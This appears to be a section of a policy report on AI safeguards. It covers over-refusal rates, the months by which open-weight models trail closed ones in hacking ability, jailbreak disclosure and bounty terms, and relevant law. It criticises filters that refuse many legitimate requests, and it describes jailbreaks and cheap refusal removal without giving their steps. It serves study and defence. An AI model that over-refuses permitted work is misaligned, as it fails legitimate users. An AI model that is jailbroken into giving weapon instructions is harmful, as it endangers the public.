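Refusing too many requests is also harmful, and it is hard to avoid when very few requests are dangerous. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 come from people planning serious harm. A filter that refuses 0.05 per cent of traffic, roughly the rate Anthropic reported for its redesigned filters in January 2026, would refuse 50,000 requests a day. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous ones, 99.8 per cent of the requests it refused would come from people who had done nothing wrong.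 In cybersecurity, these people are often defenders looking for flaws to fix.

Users who are refused may also switch to an open-weight model, where nobody monitors their use. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure systems as well as attack them. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because they work under different constraints. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once, while a defender has to fix the flaw and get the fix to every user, a delay that the Firefox attack exploited.

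### How long a head start lasts

If open-weight models eventually match closed ones, the safeguards on a hosted model limit access to its abilities only until an open-weight model catches up. Several groups' 2026 estimates of this lag range from two to seven months.

The shortest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each new open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and the date a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026.

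Estimates of how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones are longer for hacking. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the index on which GLM-5.3 scored 160.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
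| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The lag estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. Raschka and Barry both counted up to the date of their analysis. Raschka's lag for Kimi therefore grew from 64 to 93 days in the month after its release, as no better open-weight model appeared. GPT-5.5, which scored slightly above GLM-5.3, came out in April and GLM-5.3 in August, so counting only to GLM-5.3's release would give a lag of about four months, the same as AISI's result for short tasks.

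The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle new problems. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores on Epoch's hacking index come from only a few tests.

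A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test of hacking that July, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability that spring, and Kimi K3 had evidently not caught up with them. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up a few months later on AISI's simulated networks, where it matched a model from June. Its weights came out in November, a lag of about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

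All these estimates use models that people outside the developer could test. If a company keeps a stronger model to itself for months, its lead over open-weight models is longer than the table shows. The extra time helps defenders only if the company lets them use the model or its findings.

With open-weight models four to seven months behind, a hosted model's safeguards can keep a given ability from most attackers for about that long or until a working jailbreak circulates, whichever comes first. By then the company usually has a newer model with new abilities to protect. The value of this lead depends on the harm. A permanent lead of five months is very valuable if defenders can use it each time to fix what the next open-weight model will be able to attack. But the lead only postpones a disaster if a fixed level of ability is enough to cause it however well people prepare.

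Hacking is closer to the first case because an update can remove software flaws, though finding 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview helped only where somebody also fixed them in time. A five-month lead helps less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than that.

### Publishing attacks

When a researcher publishes a jailbreak, other teams can check the result and developers can repair their models. But anyone who can follow the description no longer has to discover the jailbreak, only to reuse it.

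For a hosted model, it makes sense to tell the company first and publish after it fixes the flaw, when the attack is much less useful to criminals but still useful to researchers. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. But an attacker who can remove the model's refusals for a few dollars gains little from one more published method. Disclosure is harder when an attack found on an open-weight model also works on hosted ones, since several companies may need time to respond.

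The order also fails if nobody at the company reads the report. Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the AI Frontiers article with Adam Gleave, sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google directs people to in-product feedback buttons, which have no place to describe a method. It says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

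OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a confidentiality agreement with no time limit. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It isn't clear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and allows participants to publish once they agree the timing with the company.

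In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed four changes that each company could make at once.

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality without end | Keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe the work in general terms after a repair or a deadline, and let them tell governments and other affected companies |
| Companies grade reports by secret criteria | Publish the criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals |
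| Bounties that run for a month or two on a narrow subject | Accept reports all year on every severe kind of harm |
| Companies learn about shared weaknesses separately | Exchange jailbreak data and defences routinely through the Frontier Model Forum |

In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by one standard, and notify all affected companies and governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the companies, and publish how long each company took. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process.

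The proposals would make success rates easier to check and repairs faster. But a clearinghouse would collect working attacks, making it a target for thieves, and it could do little about downloaded weights. A deadline is useful only if the company can meet it, which may be harder when the weakness is a general tendency of the model instead of a single faulty line of code. Both writers also do this kind of testing, so they would benefit from better terms, though that doesn't make their complaints wrong.

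Fear of lawsuits may also explain the silence. Legal scholars have warned that a developer who documents a risk creates evidence a victim could later use to prove negligence. A company may therefore be safer in court if it never acknowledges the report.

### Law and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to addressing these questions directly. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they fall into this category. Its voluntary code of practice calls for safeguards that are robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The code does not define robustness as a price, a number of hours or a success rate, so a company can't tell from it whether a bypass cost of $58 is too low or $14,000 is high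 enough.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, sees gaps in these rules, because a developer who publishes weights gives up the control that many standard security measures require. A duty to monitor misuse or correct faults has little effect on copies on other people's machines. The duty to assess the model before release still works, which fits the argument of Gade and colleagues.

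In the United States, a Commerce Department report in July 2024 used the marginal-risk approach and advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Officials have since issued an order that took a hosted model, Claude Fable 5, offline. Such an order works because one company can switch the model off, which nobody can do for weights that people have already downloaded. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for advanced models leaves out open ones.

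Government testers measure safeguards on open-weight models but set no required standard. CAISI called GLM-5.2's results mixed. The model helped develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but it seemed potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. A buyer choosing a model for a customer service desk could use that comparison, but it is much less relevant to an attacker who can alter the weights.

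Official advice on the spread of hacking ability increasingly addresses the people who might be attacked. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, and points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should invest in basic security and use AI in their defence. It recommends that developers combine measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and says no current approach guarantees safety.
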